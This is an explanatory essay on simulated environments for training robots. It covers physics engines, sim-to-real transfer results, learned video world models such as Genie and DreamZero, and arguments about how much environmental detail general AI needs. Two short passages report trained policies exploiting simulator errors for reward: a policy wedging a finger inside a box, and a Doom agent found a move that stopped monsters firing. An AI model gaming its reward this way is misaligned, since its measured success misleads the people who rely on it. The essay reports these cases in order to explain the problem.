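Fine contact involves stiff materials, light parts and small distances. A two-millimetre overlap between simulated objects hardly matters when a robot pushes a box, but it could determine whether a plug fits its socket. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for teaching skills to robot hands and found that none of the reported figures for how far a hand sinks into an object came from the physics that produced the motion. Readers therefore can't tell whether a learned grip depends on fingers being partly inside the object.

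A kitchen also contains many materials. Alloy assigns rigid objects, cloth, sand and liquids to different solvers, whose results must be consistent where the materials meet. When a robot pours water, the liquid solver receives the bottle's position, calculates how the water pushes against it, and can return that force to the solver for rigid objects. If the two solvers fall out of sync, the simulation can gain energy that has no physical source. Alloy checks for this and reruns the affected period with shorter time steps. For a small amount of liquid, it can also leave out the returned force, but then the water adds no load to the robot's arm.

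A learner will exploit such errors if they bring reward. For example, a policy might learn to lift a box by wedging a finger inside it, which wouldn't work on a real box. Alloy therefore grades every simulated world as it runs and freezes any that break. In one test, towers of ten blocks stood for five seconds in 1,024 worlds without error. That is reassuring, but the test covered only rigid blocks for a few seconds. Training a household robot requires a simulated kitchen that behaves correctly for hours.

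### Furnishing the world

Even with a perfect engine, somebody has to provide the shape, mass, friction and joints of every object, and a photograph shows few of these. A photo of a closed cupboard may not show which way the door opens or how hard one has to pull. Aljalbout and colleagues report that software can now guess at joints from images and video, but that a considerable gap with reality remains.

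Hickok's simulated tabletop shows how much work one small setting can take. It uses 138 household objects, a scan of a room and 22 backgrounds. Software turned photographs of about 60 real objects into three-dimensional models, and Hickok then tuned their appearance and physical properties to match the originals. The other models came from images found online or generated by AI. A person steered the simulated arm remotely to confirm that the robot could pick up every object.

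The simulation still had mistakes. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the real arm kept knocking it out of place, which Hickok blames for much of the low success at putting objects into the bin. Many of the larger objects were also 10 to 30% smaller in simulation than in reality. All the objects were rigid, which avoided the need to measure soft materials, a harder task. *GAUGE* included six fabrics, and a specialist company had to test how each one stretched, sheared and bent.

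Ready-made libraries reduce the labour of building scenes. Alloy comes with 118 object cards and has 5,423 more available to download, and its developers provide a tool that makes new cards from photographs or descriptions. Once somebody has built a scene, a computer can copy it thousands of times with no extra labour. The labour therefore depends on how varied the scenes are, not on how many hours the robot practises. This favours simulation for repetitive factory work but counts against it for a robot that must cope with anybody's home.

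Automating the whole process is still mostly a plan. In *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a cloud service that would generate varied scenes and tasks on a large scale, but in July 2026 their system could run only one task.

### How fast simulators run

Modern simulators gain most of their speed by running many copies of a scene at once on GPUs. MuJoCo Warp, by Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, is a version of MuJoCo built for this. According to *mjlab* (2026), it keeps one description of the scene and a separate state for each of thousands of worlds. Genesis and the open-source framework Newton each combine solvers for several materials. Alloy uses both MuJoCo Warp and Newton.

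*Isaac Lab* reports more than 1.6 million steps a second for a robot arm learning to open a drawer, including the time spent on learning. The test ran 16,384 worlds on eight high-end GPUs, so each world advanced only about 100 steps a second. A harder task, grasping and lifting an object with an arm and hand, reached more than 900,000 steps a second. Neither task used cameras.

Rendering camera images slows simulations down. The most realistic camera in Isaac Lab ran out of memory with more than 48 copies on one GPU, although simpler cameras could run in several thousand worlds. Gupta and Rohilla rendered depth images for 1,024 worlds on a single, less powerful GPU. Without simulating physics, they got about 70,800 images a second at 64 by 64 pixels but only 4,100 at 256 by 256, or four a second for each world.

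Simulations of soft materials also gain less from running many copies in parallel. When Gupta and Rohilla increased the number of simulated worlds from one to 64, total output rose about 39-fold for a robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet and 13-fold for poured water.

Still, training in these worlds can be quick. Gupta and Rohilla gave their engine, Alloy, to a coding agent that had never used it. On one GPU, the agent trained a simulated four-legged robot for about four minutes, not counting about three minutes of one-time setup, and the robot then walked successfully in 244 of 256 trials. A pouring task took 38.5 minutes of training, after which at least three-quarters of the water ended up in the bowl in 118 of 128 trials. Gupta and Rohilla ran these tests themselves, entirely in simulation, so the results show how quick the training is but not whether it would work on a real robot.

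### How much performance survives on a real robot

The sim-to-real gap is how much performance a policy trained in simulation loses when it runs on a physical robot. To measure it, Hickok reproduced 45 simulated arrangements of objects on a real table in an unfamiliar room. Five policies attempted each arrangement once in simulation and once with the real arm, and none had trained on data from that arm. Four were vision-language-action models, which are networks trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The fifth combined one of those four with a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

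| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |

Every policy did worse in reality than in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but their ranking stayed the same. That makes the simulation useful for choosing between policies, even though it exaggerates how good they are. Five policies are too few to be sure the ranking would hold in general. Hickok also cites a study with 1,115 attempts on real robots, in which an established simulator called SIMPLER ranked policies quite differently from how they ranked in reality.

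*HANDFUL* (2026) tested nine grasping policies that averaged 94.7% success in simulation, with little variation. But their results on the real robot varied widely, so the simulated scores were almost useless for choosing between them. The paper suggests that grasps with more stable contact transferred better, while difficult ones relied on adjustments during the grasp. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) cautions that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score.

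Other results fall between these. *Agentic RSR* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs a real scene in simulation, practises there and then controls the real robot. It completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation and 8 of those 10 in reality. On the same 18 tasks, an earlier method, Code as Policies, succeeded 50% of the time in simulation and 25.6% in reality.

*LocoManiLab* (2026) compared three policies on a humanoid robot, with 20 simulated and ten real attempts per task. The policies ranked in the same overall order in both settings, although their relative strengths varied by task. They were trained on simulated demonstrations for the simulated tests and on real ones for the real tests, so this is evidence that a simulator can rank policies, but not that skills learned in simulation transfer to a real robot.

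Some skills do transfer from simulation to the real world. Hickok mentions MolmoB0T, a policy that succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place attempts without training on any real demonstrations. But picking up and moving objects is among the easier things to simulate, and none of these results justifies confidence that skills for handling towels or soup would also transfer.

### What the remedies can repair

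Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, or how much the simulated world differs from the real one, from the performance gap, or how much that difference affects a particular policy. Only the performance gap has to be small. A slow-moving robot, for example, is less sensitive to errors in motor delay. There is also evidence that a model that is accurate in the situations that lead to success can be more useful than a uniformly accurate one.

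System identification reduces the reality gap by measuring the real system and copying the values into the simulator. Developers can weigh the bin, time the delay in the motors, or adjust friction until the simulated arm moves like the real one. This corrects wrong values but can't fix wrong equations, so no setting for mass or friction will make a simulated rigid block bend like a sponge. Measurements also go out of date as joints wear and surfaces get dirty.

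Domain randomisation is useful when developers don't know the exact values to simulate. They vary masses, friction, lighting, delays and camera positions from one simulated world to the next, so the policy has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range. If the real world falls within that range, the policy should work there too.

OpenAI made the method famous with a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's cube in 2019. For the cube, the training program automatically widened the range of variation as the policy improved. The hand handled solid objects or parts whose motion a physics engine could represent at least roughly.

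Randomisation can't cover something that the simulator leaves out. Varying the weight of a towel from 100 to 500 grams doesn't teach a robot about folds if the simulated towel is a rigid board. A robot trained on a wide range of mugs may also grip harder than most of them require, because its policy has to work for all of them. Some methods reduce this problem by training the policy to infer the current conditions from recent experience and adjust to them, much as a person walks differently after noticing ice.

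Developers can use real data to correct a simulation for effects that nobody knows how to write into the engine. They record what a real robot does, compare it with the engine's prediction, and train a network to predict the difference. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for friction, for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones, and for a soft robot arm powered by air pressure. Developers can also train the robot's policy on a mixture of simulated and real experience.

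These corrections are reliable only near the situations in the recordings. A network trained on slow pours may be badly wrong about a fast one, and it has no basis for predicting how wet flour behaves if the recordings contain only water. Collecting the recordings also requires a physical robot, as do most forms of system identification. A developer who uses simulation to avoid the expense of robots therefore still needs some, although measurements from one robot can improve thousands of simulated copies.

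## Can a world learned from video replace one built by hand?

Some networks correct a physics engine, but developers can also train a network on video to produce the whole world without one. Such a network is called a learned world model, and it predicts what an environment will do next, often given an action. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that in the company's Genie system, a ball starts rolling when the player bumps into it, although no game engine is running. Nobody has entered the ball's mass or an equation for friction. The network produces images of a rolling ball because that is what usually followed such bumps in its training videos.

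Learning worlds from video could remove much of the labour of building simulated ones. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, it said that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had traditionally been the bottleneck for general embodied agents.

### How a network generates a world

The process usually starts with compression, because raw images contain too many numbers to predict one by one. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a paper on an NVIDIA robot model discussed below, describes a typical compressor. It merges every four frames into one, shrinks height and width eightfold, and replaces the three colour values of each pixel with 16 abstract ones:

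(4 × 8 × 8 × 3) / 16 = 48

The compressed video therefore contains 48 times fewer numbers. A second network takes the recent compressed frames and an action, such as a key press, and predicts the next compressed frame. A decoder turns the predicted frame into an image for the player or agent. The system then adds the prediction to the past frames, the player or agent chooses another action, and the loop repeats.

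Developers train the second network on recordings, adjusting it until its predictions are close to what happened next. Many models make these predictions by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in steps until a plausible frame is left. Because the noise differs each time, the same action can lead to different outcomes, as it can in reality.

Some models can predict what happens next without generating images. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a network to predict only a compressed description of the next moment. To control a robot, it predicts the results of possible movements and selects the movement whose result is closest to a compressed picture of the goal. Training used more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects without further training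 there.

### Why generated worlds drift and forget

During training the network predicts from real frames, but in use it predicts from frames it has generated itself, so inaccuracies tend to accumulate. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) gives this as the reason generating a world frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video at once.

How fast they accumulate depends on whether the world damps errors or amplifies them. Suppose each frame adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After n frames, the total is:

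ε + Lε + L²ε + … + Lⁿ⁻¹ε = ε(Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose a learned world model adds an error of ε with each frame and multiplies its existing error by L. If L is 0.99, the total never exceeds 100ε. If L is 1.01, then at 24 frames a second the total reaches about 990ε after ten seconds and more than 100 million ε after a minute. Errors shrink as a ball settles into a bowl but grow in a break shot in pool. They can grow in a physics engine too, but the engine applies the same equations to a slightly wrong scene as to a correct one. A network's predictions can themselves get worse as its own frames become less like the ones it trained on.

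Forgetting has a different cause. Unlike an engine, a typical video model has no list of objects, only earlier frames. Once the frames that showed a cup on a table are too old for the network to use, it has no record of the cup and fills the table with something plausible. heise online's *Genie 3* reports that GameNGen, an earlier Google model that generated the game *Doom*, lost track of out-of-sight enemies within seconds. Willison (2024) noticed that Oasis, a generated imitation of *Minecraft*, produced an entirely new world whenever the player looked straight up or down.

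Developers can give the network more frames, but this takes more computing. At the 48-fold compression above, one minute of 720p video at 24 frames a second still comes to about 83 million numbers, and an interactive model has to use that record several times a second. Even a longer record leaves out whatever happens off camera, such as a pan of milk boiling over while the robot is facing the fridge. An engine would have kept calculating what the milk was doing, but a video model would have to infer it once the robot turned back.

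### The Genie and Cosmos models

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates worlds from a text description at 720p and 24 frames a second. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model can draw on what it generated as much as a minute earlier. Nobody programmed this consistency or gave the model a three-dimensional map. Subscribers in the United States got access in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

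Its successor, Genie 4, followed on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and more natural human movement, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double the previous limit. That comparison is misleading, because DeepMind had already claimed several minutes for Genie 3. The "previous limit" was probably the 60-second cap that Google put on public Genie 3 sessions, which kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* reports. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* still lists "a few minutes" of continuous interaction as a limitation, the same wording as for Genie 3, and warns that details and objects can change over time, especially when the user moves around.

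DeepMind now relies partly on another model to keep events coherent. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its language model Gemini "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. According to kv.by, Gemini analyses the generated frames, breaks goals into steps and checks whether each step has happened. This can keep a story consistent, but it doesn't calculate how hard two objects collide.

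NVIDIA's Cosmos models are meant mainly to produce training video for robots and vehicles. *WorldBench* (2026) reports that an earlier version was trained on more than 100 million video clips, and that developers had done little to test the claim that generated video is accurate enough to serve as simulated data.

### Have the models learned physics or only how it looks?

In 2024, Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple simulations of moving and colliding shapes. The models predicted well within the range of speeds and sizes in their training data but failed outside it. In those cases, they seemed to imitate the nearest training example instead of applying a rule. Later tests have used much larger commercial and open models, mostly on everyday scenes.

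*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed et al., 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated video with real experiments. The researchers performed 66 experiments twice each and filmed them from three angles, covering solid objects, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. A model receives the beginning of a film, or a single frame and a description, and generates the next five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated and real films, and measures how far the pixels differ. Two takes of a real experiment never match exactly, so their similarity sets the top of the scale. The study found little relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they followed physics.

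In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited this benchmark and found that part of the score had nothing to do with physics. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement. One description had a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, but the platform stood still. After the team corrected the descriptions, videos and scoring, four of the 15 pairs among the six tested models changed order, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA evaluated its latest model with both Physics-IQ and human ratings.

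Scoring a video against a single real film can also mark down correct physics, because a generated ball could obey the laws of motion and still bounce slightly to the left of the real one. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) instead tested directly whether generated videos obey physical laws. They gave eight video models the same first image and instructions for each of 40 experiments, collected 1,280 videos, and measured the motion with tracking software. They didn't rely on an AI judge for the physics because such judges are unreliable. In one test they cite, GPT-5.5 answered 88.4% of questions about objects in videos correctly but only 64.6% of questions about physics.

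A video doesn't specify units of distance or time, so the researchers chose laws in which the units cancel. A ball thrown at angle θ and speed v under gravity g reaches height H = v² sin²θ / 2g and lands at distance R = v² sin 2θ / g. Dividing H by R gives H/R = tan θ / 4, which is one quarter at 45 degrees, whatever the speed, the gravity or the scale of the picture.

The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100 overall. Cosmos 3 Super came third with 42.5, and the weakest model scored 18.8.

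| Experiment | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 93 | 99 |
| Reflection of light | 0 | 96 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 0 | 96 |
| Ball thrown at 45 degrees | 0 | 39 |
| Free fall | 18 | 35 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 5 | 26 |
| Water level as ice containing a stone melts | 0 | 15 |

*Source: Gao and colleagues, rounded.*

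Up to 15 points of each score come from a check that objects stay identifiable and the scene stays continuous. Every free-fall video passed this check, but the average score was only 26.6, so the videos earned the equivalent of 14 to 17 points out of 100 for physics. The balls fell convincingly but did not speed up correctly. But a connected-vessels video can score well if the liquid simply stays level, as it does in most pictures of liquid.

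The melting ice better illustrates the difference between following a physical law and reproducing how things look. When ordinary floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level falls, because a stone on the bottom displaces less water than it did while the ice held it up. Seedance scored 96 for the ordinary ice, but no model earned any marks for physics when the ice contained a stone.

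The scores need careful interpretation because they depend on how much each formula deducts for an error. In the test of how a pendulum's length affects its swing, an error of 20% still earns half marks. The measuring software gave 97.5 out of 100 to artificial animations that obeyed the laws, so the low scores are unlikely to come from a faulty method, though tracking may fail more often on messy generated video. Gao and colleagues found that the software's rankings matched a person's for 51.6% of video pairs, while two people's rankings matched for only 56.6%. The test did not include Genie or any other interactive model, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

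### Practising inside generated worlds

Like a physics engine, a learned world can be inaccurate and still be useful for practice, unless the agent learns to exploit its errors. In Ha and Schmidhuber's learned version of *Doom* (2018), the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing, which didn't work in the real game. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) argues more generally that a world with unreliable physics, such as one in which people seem to walk backwards, can't be trusted to train an agent for reality.

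The best evidence that such training can work comes from *Minecraft*. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model called Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded play. An agent then practised only inside the model, which runs at 21 frames a second on one GPU and has a memory of about ten seconds. When they put the agent into the real game, it became the first to find diamonds without having practised there. Finding diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts.

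That is a low success rate for a difficult task, but the transfer was real. Only a small share of the recordings had to include the players' key presses, so the model could learn most of its world from plain video. However, *Minecraft* is a favourable case because it consists of large blocks and follows exact rules, and the researchers tested the agent in the same game that the recordings came from. Handling objects in a kitchen involves much finer contact, and no one has 2,500 hours of recordings from every kitchen a robot might enter.

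There is less evidence for Genie so far. Parker-Holder and Fruchter put DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA into Genie 3 worlds and gave it goals to reach. Genie didn't receive the goals and only generated the results of the agent's movements. They published examples but no success rates, and reaching a place in a generated world doesn't show that the agent would do better anywhere else. Agents could also do little directly in Genie 3 worlds except move around. In DeepMind's Genie 4 demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon plans a robot's task and passes each step to Genie as a text caption, and Genie generates a video of a robot carrying out the plan. A caption contains much less detail than a motor command, so this tests the plan better than it tests the robot's control.

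Testing a policy demands less of a model than training one, because the policy doesn't adapt to the model's errors. In December 2025, Google's Gemini Robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, in which a video model generated what a two-armed robot's cameras would see. The team compared the model's predictions for eight versions of a policy with more than 1,600 real trials and reported that it correctly identified which versions would do better. Hickok's hand-built simulator also ranked policies correctly. Both the policies and the video model were Google's, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

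Worlds learned from video may suit driving better than cooking, because a car should avoid touching other objects. Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia.

### Predicting images and movements together

A world action model predicts future camera images and the robot's own movements at the same time, so the world model becomes part of the robot's policy. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe NVIDIA's version, DreamZero, with a formula that in simplified form reads:

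p(images, movements | past) = p(images | past) × p(movements | past, images)

The first factor concerns what the scene will look like if the task goes well, and the second concerns which movements would produce those images. Almost any video, including film of people, can help with the first, and only the second requires recordings of the robot's movements. By comparison, a vision-language-action model usually starts from a network trained on still images and text, which contain little information about how things move.

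DreamZero started as a video model with 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings from a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes and shops. On familiar types of task with new objects in new rooms, it completed 62.2% of the steps on average, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks it hadn't been trained on, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it completed 39.5% of the steps, compared with 16.3%. On a different robot, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but fully completed only 22.5% of attempts.

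Between 12 and 20 minutes of video of people or another robot doing new tasks, with no separate record of the movements, also improved its performance on those tasks by more than 42% in relative terms.

DreamZero avoids most of the drift that affects generated worlds because it runs on a real robot. It plans movement in bursts of up to 1.6 seconds, and after each one, real camera images replace the predicted ones in its memory, so errors have little time to build up. An agent that practises entirely inside a generated world has no real images to correct its errors. The original program took 5.7 seconds to plan each burst, which was too slow to react to anything. NVIDIA cut this to 0.15 seconds with newer chips and a series of shortcuts.

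Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then accurately carried out the wrong plan. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video models would directly produce better robots. This is plausible for mistakes such as reaching for the wrong object, but less certain for tasks that depend on force, because two grips can look identical on camera when only one is strong enough to hold.

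*Cosmos Policy*, also from NVIDIA, adds a third prediction, an estimate of how likely the predicted situation is to end in success. It fine-tunes a smaller video model on 185 demonstrations of four two-armed tasks, and the robot averaged 93.6% in real-world tests. Without the earlier training on video, the same network's score for folding shirts fell from 99.5 to 80.8, so that training helped.

The robot can also compare several movements before it acts. For each candidate, the model predicts three possible futures and scores each five times. The robot then carries out the candidate with the best result. This raised the robot's scores on two difficult tasks by 12.5 points, but planning two seconds of movement took about five seconds.

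### What the recordings leave out

At first this kind of planning didn't work well because the demonstrations contained only successes, and any learned world model can mispredict events that are missing from its training data. When the task was to open a plastic bag by its slider, for example, the model could fail to predict that the gripper would lose hold of the slider. Its predictions became accurate enough to help only after the developers added 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including failures.

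Yu and Inamura (2026) explain the general problem in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, but they report no experiments. A recording shows what usually follows an action under the conditions in which people chose to take it, which may differ from what would follow under other conditions. People pull a slider when they have a firm hold on it, so their recordings suggest that pulling opens the bag. A learner that is still making mistakes will often pull without a firm hold, a situation for which a model trained on experts has the least data. Ma and Narayanan's requirement that an agent learn causes by acting therefore applies to the world model too, because its training video must include actions performed badly.

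Learned models ease the practical limit on digital environments, but unevenly. They make varied scenes much less work to create, since a one-sentence prompt can replace weeks of modelling by hand, and they can show smoke, cloth and crowds, which are hard to program. They suit tasks that need only a rough prediction of the next few seconds, such as finding a way through a building or choosing which object to reach for.

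Worlds learned from video don't yet supply the long, exact practice at walking that a hand-built engine provides. Genie 4 runs for minutes, not hours, and Genie 3's 24 images a second are far slower than the combined speed of the many worlds an engine can run in parallel when it doesn't have to draw them. The leading models produce pictures, and Genie 4 also produces sound, but none produces a sense of touch, because their training videos don't contain it. Ye and colleagues suggest that future models could also predict touch and force, but touch recordings are still scarce.

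The two approaches can also work together, with a physics engine calculating contacts between objects and a neural network making the images realistic. In either case, part of the expense moves from building scenes to recording the world. Much of that recording is already done, because people have filmed their surroundings for decades. The missing recordings are mostly of robots handling objects, including their movements and failures, and producing them requires robots.

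## How much detail does an environment need to produce general intelligence?

Towels, soup and fingertips are hard to simulate, but this affects whether embodied AI comes first only if general AI has to learn from that kind of detail. Ma and Narayanan ask for a "sufficiently complex" digital environment but don't say how complex that is. No accepted theory gives a threshold, so most of the argument draws on the history of AI and on evolution.

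### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described two opposing hypotheses. The easy-paths hypothesis is that many environments would lead a powerful enough learner to general intelligence. The hard-paths hypothesis is that few would, and that a learner in most environments would get stuck with narrow skills.

Ngo assumed that training would keep working roughly as it does now, through many small adjustments that each improve performance. An environment can then fail to produce general intelligence either because it rewards narrow skill at least as much, or because no series of small improvements leads to general intelligence. In a game with a hundred fixed levels, for example, a network can memorise a solution to each one, while learning to reason about unfamiliar levels might take many steps that bring no immediate gain.

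Ngo's evidence was that researchers had repeatedly chosen tasks that seemed to require general intelligence, then found that the tasks could be solved without it. Programs mastered chess, Go and the strategy game *StarCraft* without becoming good at anything else. Training rewards a learner for doing well on the tasks it is given, and he saw no principled way to reward a learner for doing well on tasks it has never seen.

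One critic objected that researchers were not running out of environments. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a program that applied the rules correctly. Agents still struggled with old Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, so more games would not have helped, and GPT-3 had not been trained on all of its text even once. Ngo replied that this did not settle whether better environments would bring general intelligence much closer. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times more computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. He conceded that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for later decades.

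His reply is sound, since the existence of unsolved games doesn't show that solving them would produce general intelligence. But chess and Go are also weak evidence for hard paths, because each program practised only one game. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 had made him think the environment mattered less than he had supposed, and later language models are further evidence that a narrow environment can produce broad abilities.

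Ngo and another researcher also disagreed about how to interpret a system's failures. If a network trained on text can't reason, the text may not require reasoning, or the network may have the wrong design. Ngo thought abilities come mainly from the training task. The other researcher expected a better design to succeed with the same text. If that's right, a richer environment would be the wrong fix.

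### What evolution's environment supplied

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence from scratch, and it did so with the entire physical world as its environment. Some people think the complexity of that world was crucial and will be very hard to reproduce.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued in a podcast interview that almost all of the environment's complexity came from other organisms. A hunted animal faces predators that improve as it does, and social animals have to anticipate one another. A simulation of evolution would include this complexity without extra computation, because it has to simulate the other organisms anyway.

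Christiano also doubted that intelligence depends on fine physical detail. A simulation could use arbitrary, complicated rules for how materials break under stress, and these would serve about as well as real chemistry. The difference would matter only once the creatures built technology that relied on the materials' properties, and by then they would already be intelligent.

In this argument, becoming intelligent is separate from knowing how our world works. A creature that grew up among invented materials might reason well and still misjudge how hard it can squeeze a real glass. It would have to learn that afterwards, though perhaps quickly.

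Physics may also matter because it affects the range of things a creature can do. Ngo listed features that might have steered our ancestors towards general intelligence, including large groups, long childhoods, cooperative hunting, teaching, vocal ability and dexterous fingers. Many of these involve other people, which fits Christiano's view. Dexterous fingers, however, make intelligence more useful only where there are many things to make and do with them. Ngo thought this kind of flexible handling would be very hard to simulate, and that the best video games were far from supporting it. But physics can be flexible without being accurate, as in *Minecraft*, where players can build working machines even though most of the physics is unrealistic.

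Ngo imagined giving another species as many neurons as a human, without adding weight or energy use or otherwise changing its body. He expected most species to gain only narrow abilities, even over a hundred million years. Nobody can run that experiment, and it is less relevant to AI because it assumes that language has to evolve from nothing, which requires speakers and listeners to develop together. A network can start with the language people have already written down.

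The fact that Earth produced us doesn't show that its environment wasn't very special. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that every intelligent species will find that its own planet produced intelligence, even if only one life-bearing planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> did so.

They therefore looked for abilities that evolved more than once, since our existence guarantees only that an ability evolved once. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use. So did crows, one of which bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. A sea floor and a forest are very different habitats, so this is good evidence that complex learning doesn't require one special habitat. It doesn't show the same for human-level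 intelligence, which has no second example. These animals also all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and evolving neurons may have been the improbable step.

The weight of such evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. That makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves fairly easily, almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. Without the assumption, they think the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, although the record rules out many possible reasons for the difficulty.

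### What it would cost to repeat evolution

In a 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra used evolution to estimate how much computing might be needed. Nervous systems have existed for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at a time, mostly with brains like a tiny worm's, each equivalent to about 10<sup>4</sup> arithmetic operations a second:

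10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> operations

Cotra gave this estimate only a 10% weight, and others have used it mainly as an upper limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the estimate covers brains but not the world that stimulates them. He thought the error could be many orders of magnitude, meaning many factors of ten. If the environment costs r times as much as the agents, the total is:

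total = 10<sup>41</sup> × (1 + r)

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary computers become ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, including the environment would make the computation affordable 6.7 × log<sub>10</sub>(1 + r) years later. The last column of the table gives the result if better algorithms cut the agents' computation by a factor of a hundred but leave the environment's unchanged.

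| Cost of environment relative to agents | Total operations | Delay | Total with agents 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 3 to 4 months | 1.1 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| The same | 2 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 years | 1.01 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| A thousand times | 10<sup>44</sup> | 20 years | 10<sup>44</sup> |

An environment that takes a tenth as much compute as its agents adds little to the total at first. But once the agents need only a hundredth of their original compute, the environment accounts for more than 90% of what remains. If the environment takes a thousand times as much compute as the agents, improving the agents' algorithms saves almost none of the total.

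Cotra noted that when a system is trained on text, images or video, running the environment takes almost no computing. For agents that played video games, she believed the game engine and the agent needed roughly similar amounts, and she expected the agent's share to grow.

According to a reply to Sempere, setting aside 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second for the environment would add only 40% to Cotra's total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives each ten-metre square about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, or roughly the capacity of one powerful graphics card. Sempere estimated that *Minecraft* needs about half that. He answered that the squares couldn't run independently, because animals, objects and weather move between them. If the 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations were instead divided among the animals, each of 10<sup>21</sup> worms would get only about 4,000 operations a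 second for its surroundings.

So the budget could cover a simulation of the whole Earth at roughly the level of a video game, but not the fine contact that a robot hand needs. That would be enough if Christiano is right about how much physical detail is needed.

Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. Their stated inputs give a lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>, since 10<sup>25</sup> neurons, each needing at least one operation per simulated second, would have to run a billion times faster than in life. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. They thought a skilled designer could avoid much of evolution's waste, but could not say whether that would save "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

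They thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one most like nature. A designer could reward abstract reasoning directly, whereas nature also selected for fast reflexes and resistance to parasites. They also considered giving simulated creatures robot bodies, so that the physics would be real and would not have to be computed. But robots live in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution with them might take millions of years. This rules out robot bodies as a quick substitute for evolution's environment, although a robot that starts with a trained network has far less to learn.

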